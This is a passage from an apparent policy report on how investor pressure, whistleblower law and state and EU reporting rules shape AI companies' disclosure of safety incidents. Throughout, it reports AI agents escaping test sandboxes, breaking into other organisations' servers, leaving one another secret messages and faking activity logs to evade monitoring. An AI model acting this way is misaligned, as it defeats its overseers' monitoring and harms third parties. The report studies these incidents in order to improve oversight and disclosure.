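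Investors thus affect employees mostly indirectly. When they pay more for a company's shares, they raise the value of the equity the company can take away from its staff. Witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in 2024 that record valuations could make it harder for employees to speak up about safety, as Miller reported. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Microsoft and Google, added that promotions and raises pushed staff to release products quickly. These are informed opinions, but they include no documented case of an employee hiding an incident to protect the value of their shares, and anyone who had done so would have little reason to come forward.

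### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024). This was much harsher than ordinary vesting, because OpenAI was threatening to take back shares that employees had already earned.

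The separation letter gave employees 60 days to sign, but Gizmodo reported that some had only a week. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

Altman apologized. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained company documents that both men had signed, which made these accounts harder to believe (passage quoted by Hasnain). Executives sometimes sign documents without reading every clause, so the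 signatures do not prove that either man knew. In a 2025 court filing, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov, who had by then joined its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of having lied to employees about what he knew (Fortune, 2025).

On May 23, six days after the first Vox story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were those to whom the company had made the same promise.

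The agreements would have discouraged a former employee from revealing a safety incident, since almost any account of one is unflattering. But nobody has shown that investors asked for them. The provision appeared in the year OpenAI created a for-profit business and could first give its staff equity, so it is unclear from the date whether managers wanted to please investors or had copied aggressive terms from elsewhere.

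In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked companies to adopt four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
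- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies would let employees discuss risks publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The letter did not describe any hidden incidents. The signers may have known of none, or their confidentiality agreements may have stopped them from describing those they knew about. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which safety teams gradually lose resources to commercial priorities until some of their members speak out. Employees can complain about budgets and priorities in this way without revealing any particular failure.

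In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up their right to a whistleblower award. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC does not normally reveal whether it is investigating a complaint, and no penalty against OpenAI is publicly known.

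Conditions for employees have improved since then, at least on paper. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and California has passed a law to protect some AI whistleblowers. But employees who lose their jobs can still lose their unvested shares. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other employees may still conclude that raising concerns could put their jobs at risk.

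### Which reports the law protects

Suppose an engineer at a private AI developer in California learns that the company's agents have twice escaped their test environments, and that managers intend to sell the agents without fixing the cause. The escapes did no harm, and no statute forbids the sale. The table shows whether the main laws would protect the engineer from retaliation for reporting this.

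| Law | Would it protect the engineer? | Who could receive the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | No, because it mainly covers listed companies and reports of fraud | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Only if the engineer reasonably believes the company has also broken securities law | The SEC |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Only if managing such risks is part of the engineer's job and the danger is catastrophic | The state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues |
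| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably, if the danger is "substantial and specific" | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or certain colleagues |

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to a whistleblower award. A penalty of that size is trivial for a company about to raise billions of dollars.

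The SEC also pays whistleblowers. Someone whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects. To make up for the $2 million in unvested shares, the engineer in the earlier example would need to help the SEC collect between $6.7 million and $20 million. But the SEC pays only for violations of securities law, so an engineer who proved only that an agent was dangerous would receive no award.

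Legal protection can also depend on whom an employee tells first. Paul Somers, a vice president at a listed real estate company, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

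Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, and Anthropic's employees gained that protection when the company listed its shares. An OpenAI employee who suspects that managers are misleading investors has less protection. Most people would raise such a worry with their manager first, and at a private company they could lose their job for doing so before either federal law applied.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to covering lawful but dangerous conduct. It bars frontier developers, which train the most powerful models, from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports, according to the text on FindLaw.

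SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this definition ambiguous, and notes that all employees can report violations of SB 53 itself. A member of the safety team would probably qualify, but a product engineer who happens to discover a danger might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

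Second, the risk must be very large. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Investors' losses do not count toward the $1 billion, because a fall in the value of equity is not property damage under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*. An employee could argue that an escaped agent might one day cause a catastrophe, but a court would have to agree that the belief was reasonable.

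SB 53 may help more with reporting inside companies. Large developers must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share summaries with officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 of the unapproved test in India from an employee, so a regular route to the board could be valuable, although the board can still decide not to share what it learns.

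The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover many more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that such a failure had occurred, and the danger would not have to be illegal or catastrophic.

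The bill's wording leaves doubt about whether it would protect an employee who wants the public to know about a near miss or other well-handled incident. If the engineer's managers had fixed the fault promptly but kept the escapes secret, that might not count as a failure to respond to the danger. The bill also protects reports of security lapses, but only lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, for example by stealing it. A report that an agent broke into someone else's server might not qualify.

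A whistleblower who won a case under the bill would get the job back, with double the lost pay and compensation for other losses. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example spent a year out of work. Double the lost salary would be $600,000, but $1 million in shares would have vested in that year. The award would exceed the engineer's losses only if the court also compensated for the shares, and the bill does not mention them. But the bill forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", so it would probably stop a company from cancelling a former employee's vested equity over a protected report.

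The Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to a committee in May 2025, according to a June 2026 version of Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment was still a proposal as of late August 2026.

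Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* points out that workers in nuclear power and aviation already have whistleblower laws specific to their industries. They also have regulators who know what to do with a report. Theranos's employees had such regulators too, and wrote to the agencies that inspect laboratories. An AI engineer who is free to write to the government may still have trouble finding an office that can act.

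### Presenting a safety concern as investor deception

Employees can work around some of these gaps by reporting that a company misled investors about a danger. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, did this in 2021. She copied thousands of pages of internal research, gave documents to The Wall Street Journal and lawmakers, and filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. Many of the problems in the documents, such as harm to teenagers' mental health, were not clearly illegal, but her lawyers argued that Facebook had deceived its shareholders about them.

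The complaint about hate speech shows how this worked. Facebook had publicly emphasized that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found more than 90 percent before any user reported it. Internal researchers estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of all the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be correct, because the first covered only the hate speech Facebook removed. An investor who heard only that figure might have thought the problem was nearly solved, so giving it alone would be a half-truth if the difference was material.

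Facebook replied that its filings gave investors the information they needed. There is no public record of the SEC bringing a case over Haugen's complaints. Facebook's share price fell about 5 percent the day after Haugen's first television interview, but the company's services were also down for about six hours that day. The complaints may have mattered most as protection for Haugen, because reporting to the SEC qualified her for Dodd-Frank's safeguards and giving documents to a newspaper did not.

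Money also mattered in Haugen's case. She told The New York Times that she could manage financially because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. An employee whose savings were all in unsold Facebook shares would have faced a harder choice.

An employee of a private AI company could use the same approach during a funding round. A log of an agent's escape would be good evidence for the SEC if managers had told investors that their agents never escaped. The employee would have a weak case if managers had said nothing about escapes. The employee would also need to reasonably believe that securities law had been broken, which is difficult when the incident is too small to matter to a trillion-dollar company.

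Even a successful complaint might not make anyone safer. The SEC can penalize a company for misleading its shareholders, but it cannot order the company to repair a model. A developer could respond by improving its risk disclosures and leaving its test environments unchanged.

### The dismissals and resignations of 2026

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff while it was trying to raise money from investors. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not publish details but told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

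Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

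The three also published a letter on October 8, in which they denied leaking to a news site any concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access, and that current employees had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

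None of these accounts mentions pressure from an investor. Balesni's phrase about the company's interests could refer to its valuation, its competitive position or its relations with regulators. The dismissals could not have kept METR's findings on the break-in from investors, because METR had already published a detailed report in late August. But the dismissals could still limit what evaluators learn later. If Korbak's account is right, other employees now have a reason to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI's vague public explanation may have much the same effect even if its account is the correct one, because staff cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals.

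Whistleblower law might not help an employee in Korbak's position. The laws in the table protect reports to government bodies or to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. An employee who gives an evaluator more than the company has authorized may therefore have no special protection, even if the company invited the evaluator in.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism does not single out investors.

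Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, about ten weeks before its shares began trading. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six, shortly before the company listed. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence.

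Coxon's sincerity is easier to believe because he gave up the shares, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He did not reveal a hidden incident. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that it would under pressure to race. He spoke of an excessive fear of OpenAI and China, not of pressure from investors. Investors may add to the pressure to race because they prefer to fund the leader, but this is an inference, not something Coxon reported.

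Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said current models posed little risk. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that no bank managing a stock offering would have wanted such a statement weeks before the sale, and treated the timing as a coincidence.

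Hubinger's statement suggests that the approaching offering had not stopped Anthropic's senior staff from speaking about general risks. It is weaker evidence about whether they would speak about specific incidents. Warnings about future AI have long been part of Anthropic's public image, but an employee who announced that a model had broken into a particular company last month would be revealing confidential facts. Companies may tolerate general warnings much more readily than disclosures of this kind.

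### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what employees publish. An employee's account could reveal trade secrets or help criminals. For example, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. An employee who publicly described that flaw before anyone had fixed it would have put other companies at risk.

An orderly announcement can also be more accurate than a leak and fairer to victims. Anthropic withdrew part of its July account after further study, and a single employee with access to half the logs might have made worse mistakes. The companies whose systems Anthropic's models had entered deserved to hear about it from Anthropic before they read about it in the news. At a listed company, a leak to a few investors would let them trade before everyone else.

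These reasons justify limiting what employees reveal and to whom, at least for a time, but not OpenAI's old exit agreements, which forbade criticism even when it contained no secrets. They are also poor reasons to oppose confidential reports to a regulator, who can check, without helping any rival or hacker, whether the company has warned the victims.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who knows of a dangerous but lawful release cannot rely on this immunity. Congress could extend it to reports of serious danger while still letting companies sue employees who sell the same secrets to a competitor.

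Companies can also make it easier to distinguish legitimate enforcement of confidentiality rules from retaliation. They could specify in writing what an employee assigned to work with an outside evaluator may share, and have someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that follows. They could also let shares keep vesting until the review ends. In the earlier example, a six-month review would protect $500,000 of the engineer's shares, and an employer with a sound case for dismissal could easily afford the extra vesting.

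## Legal duties to report incidents to regulators

Securities law usually requires a company to disclose an incident only if investors would care about it. Under AI reporting laws, the duty to report depends on how much harm or danger the incident involved, so these laws can apply to a private company that has told its investors nothing. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has required incident reporting for the most capable models since August 2025.

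### What the laws require

California's law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
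- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count during a test designed to provoke such deception.

Deception is the only one of the four incident types that can be reportable without anyone being harmed. If spies copied a model's weights but hurt no one, the developer would not have to report the theft. The developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

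New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

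The RAISE Act also requires a large private developer to give the office a list of everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. OpenAI, for example, would have to name the OpenAI Foundation. The office will know who some of a company's main funders are, but the law does not require the company to disclose what it has told those funders. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that deals with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

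The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

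- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death linked to a chatbot could have to be reported to regulators in Europe, but probably not in California unless the developer had lost control of the model.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

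Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for these systems but did not roll back duties already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 will have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply, although it is not one of the high-risk requirements.

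| | California | New York | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with models in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes national authorities | Mostly national authorities |
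| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Depends on the member state |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive some of the serious incident reports. Under California and New York law, all frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so.

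None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. California and New York exempt these reports from public records requests, though officials may share them with other parts of government. California must produce an annual summary, without company names, from January 2027, and New York must do the same a year later.

Federal law could still override the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state AI laws, as The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If a federal reporting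 rule is adopted, both states can let developers comply with it instead, provided it is at least as strict as their own.

### Whether companies had to report the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of SB 53. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in itself and announced it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

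California's AI law has an exclusion for testing, but it applies only to deception that the test was designed to provoke. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The better reason for not reporting is that nobody had died or been injured, and officials did not see a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

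That second judgment is debatable. METR's report in late August found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. Snow testified before METR published this, so he may not have known about it. Even after the report, the office did not sound keen to apply the law. It told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer.

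The summer's other incidents were more clearly outside the law's scope. The day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described how another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's break-ins and similar incidents at Meta were not covered either.

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. It is unclear when the company found out, so the nondisclosure may reflect slow discovery, lawful silence or something worse, and nothing ties it to the company's fundraising. The European rules might have applied if the hijacking did serious harm to property. The AI Office does not publish the reports it receives, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

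State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations were due on November 16.

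No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state's first annual summary may well show no incidents, even though AI models repeatedly broke into other organizations' computers during the year.

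### How the rules affect a company that needs money

A fixed deadline limits managers' freedom to choose when to report, but how much depends on when the law starts counting. Suppose the deletion of customer records in the invented case had qualified as a critical safety incident. An engineer noticed it on March 20, the safety team classified it on April 2, and the company told a regulator on April 10. If California counts from March 20, the report was due on April 4 and arrived six days late. If a company "discovers" a critical safety incident only when it recognizes it as one, the report was due on April 17 and arrived on time. New York would have counted from when the company had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. If the logs made that clear on March 20, the report was due on March 23.

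Neither law covers Anthropic's false murder tip, but the company's response can also be compared with their deadlines. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, which is well within California's limit but six days past New York's.

A short deadline also means early reports will contain mistakes. Anthropic had to correct its July account in September, and OpenAI's staff revealed further details of the Hugging Face break-in at a security conference in August, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both states allow developers to amend a report when they learn more, but neither requires them to, so a company could file a mild first version on time and never update it.

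In Verrecchia's model, companies stay silent when disclosure costs too much. A confidential report to a state office costs much less than a public announcement because it doesn't inform rivals or alarm customers, but it also leaves investors uninformed. In the earlier dilution example, managers could report an incident to California on day 15, close the funding round on day 20 and tell the public on day 30. They would have met the state's deadline, and the existing shareholders would still have gained about $455 million at the new shareholders' expense.

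Investors can partly solve this problem themselves. SB 53 exempts the state's copy of a report from public records requests, but it does not stop a developer from telling an investor that it has filed one. Before buying shares, an investor could therefore require the company to state in writing whether it has reported any critical safety incidents. A false answer could be securities fraud, and a dated report in the state's files would make it hard for managers to claim that they did not know about the incident.

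The annual summaries may also prompt investors to ask developers about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that a summary listing one incident would make investors suspect all of them, and those with nothing to report would want to say so. If a summary listed none, investors might take that as a sign of safety, when it mostly reflects a narrow definition of a reportable incident.

That definition leaves out nearly all near misses, which are the easiest incidents for a company to keep secret because there may be no victim to complain. The law also does not count falls in share value, so a $100 billion drop in a developer's value would not make an incident reportable if the incident hurt nobody and damaged nothing.

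If the duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company can also benefit from not looking. The murder tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and a deadline based on discovery would not have started during that time. SB 53 addresses this indirectly by requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. But the law doesn't prescribe particular standards for these documents, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, so a company can promise little. Article 55 is stronger on this point because it makes keeping track of serious incidents a duty in itself.

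Any member of the public, including a victim, may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face could have filed a report without waiting for OpenAI. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban resembles the rule against half-truths in securities law, but it applies whether or not anyone is buying shares. A developer might violate it by reassuring the public about its control over its models while concealing a serious loss of control.

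### Fines compared with the gain from delay

The state fines are far smaller than the sums in a large funding round. The table compares the maximum fines with the $455 million gain in the dilution example, but does not account for lawsuits or lost trust.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught at which the fine cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | None, because the gain is larger even if exposure is certain |
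| New York, later violation | $3 million | None, for the same reason |
| EU, company with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | 76% |
| EU, company with $100 billion in revenue | $3 billion | 15% |

With a 20 percent chance of exposure, California's fine would deter a company in that example only if the hidden loss were below about $2.2 million. The state could fine a company for several violations, but it would need more than 2,000 violations to reach the $2.27 billion needed to deter the delay.

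This comparison makes the reporting laws look slightly weaker than they are. The laws penalize a company for not telling the regulator, but the company gains by not telling investors, and it can tell the regulator without telling investors. Its main financial reason to hide an incident from California would be fear of a leak, but even that could outweigh the fine. If managers thought a report had a 5 percent chance of reaching investors before the round closed, filing it would cost existing shareholders about $23 million on average. Breaking the law would save those shareholders money, even if the company were sure to pay the full $1 million fine later.

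Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine for failing to report an incident. Under the EU's data protection law, companies have 72 hours to report a data breach and can be fined up to 2 percent of their worldwide revenue if they miss the deadline. When Booking.com reported a breach 22 days late in 2019, the Dutch authority fined it €475,000.

A regulator that can stop a company from operating has much more influence. In October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was struck by a car and then hit by a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging, and it later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the crash, which stopped the service there. General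 Motors, which had put billions of dollars into Cruise, then recorded the $478 million restructuring cost described earlier and stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

The Cruise case is one of the clearest examples of a company giving a regulator an incomplete account of an AI incident, but it provides no good evidence of investor pressure. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

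California has no comparable power over AI models under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no emergency response mechanism and does not require companies to reduce the catastrophic risks they identify, even substantial ones. The advocacy group also complains that the state cannot verify whether companies are keeping their commitments.

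### Evidence from other industries

A near miss led to aviation's confidential reporting system, the best known of its kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

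The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must still notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, so the confidential program supplements a mandatory one.

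Denmark's experience suggests that the threat of punishment strongly discourages people from reporting their mistakes. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from prosecution if they reported their mistakes, and made it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980. This is good evidence that protection increases reporting, though Denmark changed several things at once, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. American airline deaths have fallen enormously since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and navigation equipment also contributed.

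Mandatory reporting works poorly when the people who must report do not recognize what they have seen. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department studied cases in which hospital care harmed patients. About 60 percent of the cases happened in states with reporting systems. Only 12 percent of all the cases met the states' requirements for reporting, and hospitals reported 1 percent. The inspector general thought hospitals had mostly failed to identify the cases rather than hidden them. AI developers with limited monitoring could easily have the same problem, and higher fines for late reports would do little to fix it.

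Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent on average. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to notify people affected by an incident.

Lessons from aviation incident reporting apply only partly to AI companies. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a license, and a regulator's promise not to punish the pilot removes most of that fear. Managers at an AI developer may fear investors more than the regulator. Waiving a $1 million fine would hardly affect whether they report an incident, so confidentiality probably matters more to them than leniency.

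### Proposals for broader reporting

Several proposals would combine mandatory and voluntary reports. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argued for a hybrid system in a 2024 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Companies would have to report the most serious incidents and could choose to report others. Members of the public could also submit reports. Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford proposed a related system in 2025, modeled on the way doctors, patients and drug companies report side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Gailmard also contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended incident reporting and helped shape SB 53.

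Reports from users would weaken a company's control over whether an incident becomes known. Managers who know that customers may report an incident anyway have less to gain from delaying disclosure. In Dye's terms, investors would be less willing to believe that a silent company had nothing to disclose. But users can't report incidents they don't see, such as an agent escaping inside a company's network, so wider reporting from outside the company would work best for products already on sale.

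Wei and Heim set out seven choices that a government has to make about incident reporting, rather than recommending one system for every purpose. The choices include who submits and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens after a report. The most important is the system's goal, given the tension they found between learning from failures and punishing them. SB 53 has the compulsory reports and small penalties of a system for holding companies responsible. Its confidentiality rules would suit a system for learning, but its definition of an incident excludes most of the near misses that developers could learn from.

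The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, favors keeping voluntary information-sharing separate from mandatory reports. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Engineers might speak more freely in such a channel than in a mandatory report that could lead to a fine. The channel could also have carried a quick warning about the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited to escape. But investors and the public would learn nothing from it, and members could decide among themselves how much to tell anyone else, so it makes sense only in addition to mandatory reports.

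Evaluators working inside companies would help more directly with discovering incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legislation to put them inside frontier laboratories. Newsom's September order also asked for recommendations on requiring external evaluators. An evaluator with access to the logs could find an escaped agent without waiting for managers to look, and could question a decision to classify the escape as minor.

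The evaluators' legal powers would matter a great deal. OpenAI invited outside researchers, including METR, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. An evaluator with a legal right of access could have asked what managers knew in May, which is what an investor would most want to know.

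The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a model for AI evaluators. It has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them on after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. They work for the government, so the plant cannot fire them over their reports. AI evaluators would need similar independence, along with clear rules about whom they can tell about their findings. If they reported only to the company, they would improve its safety work but do little for disclosure.

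### Objections to mandatory reporting

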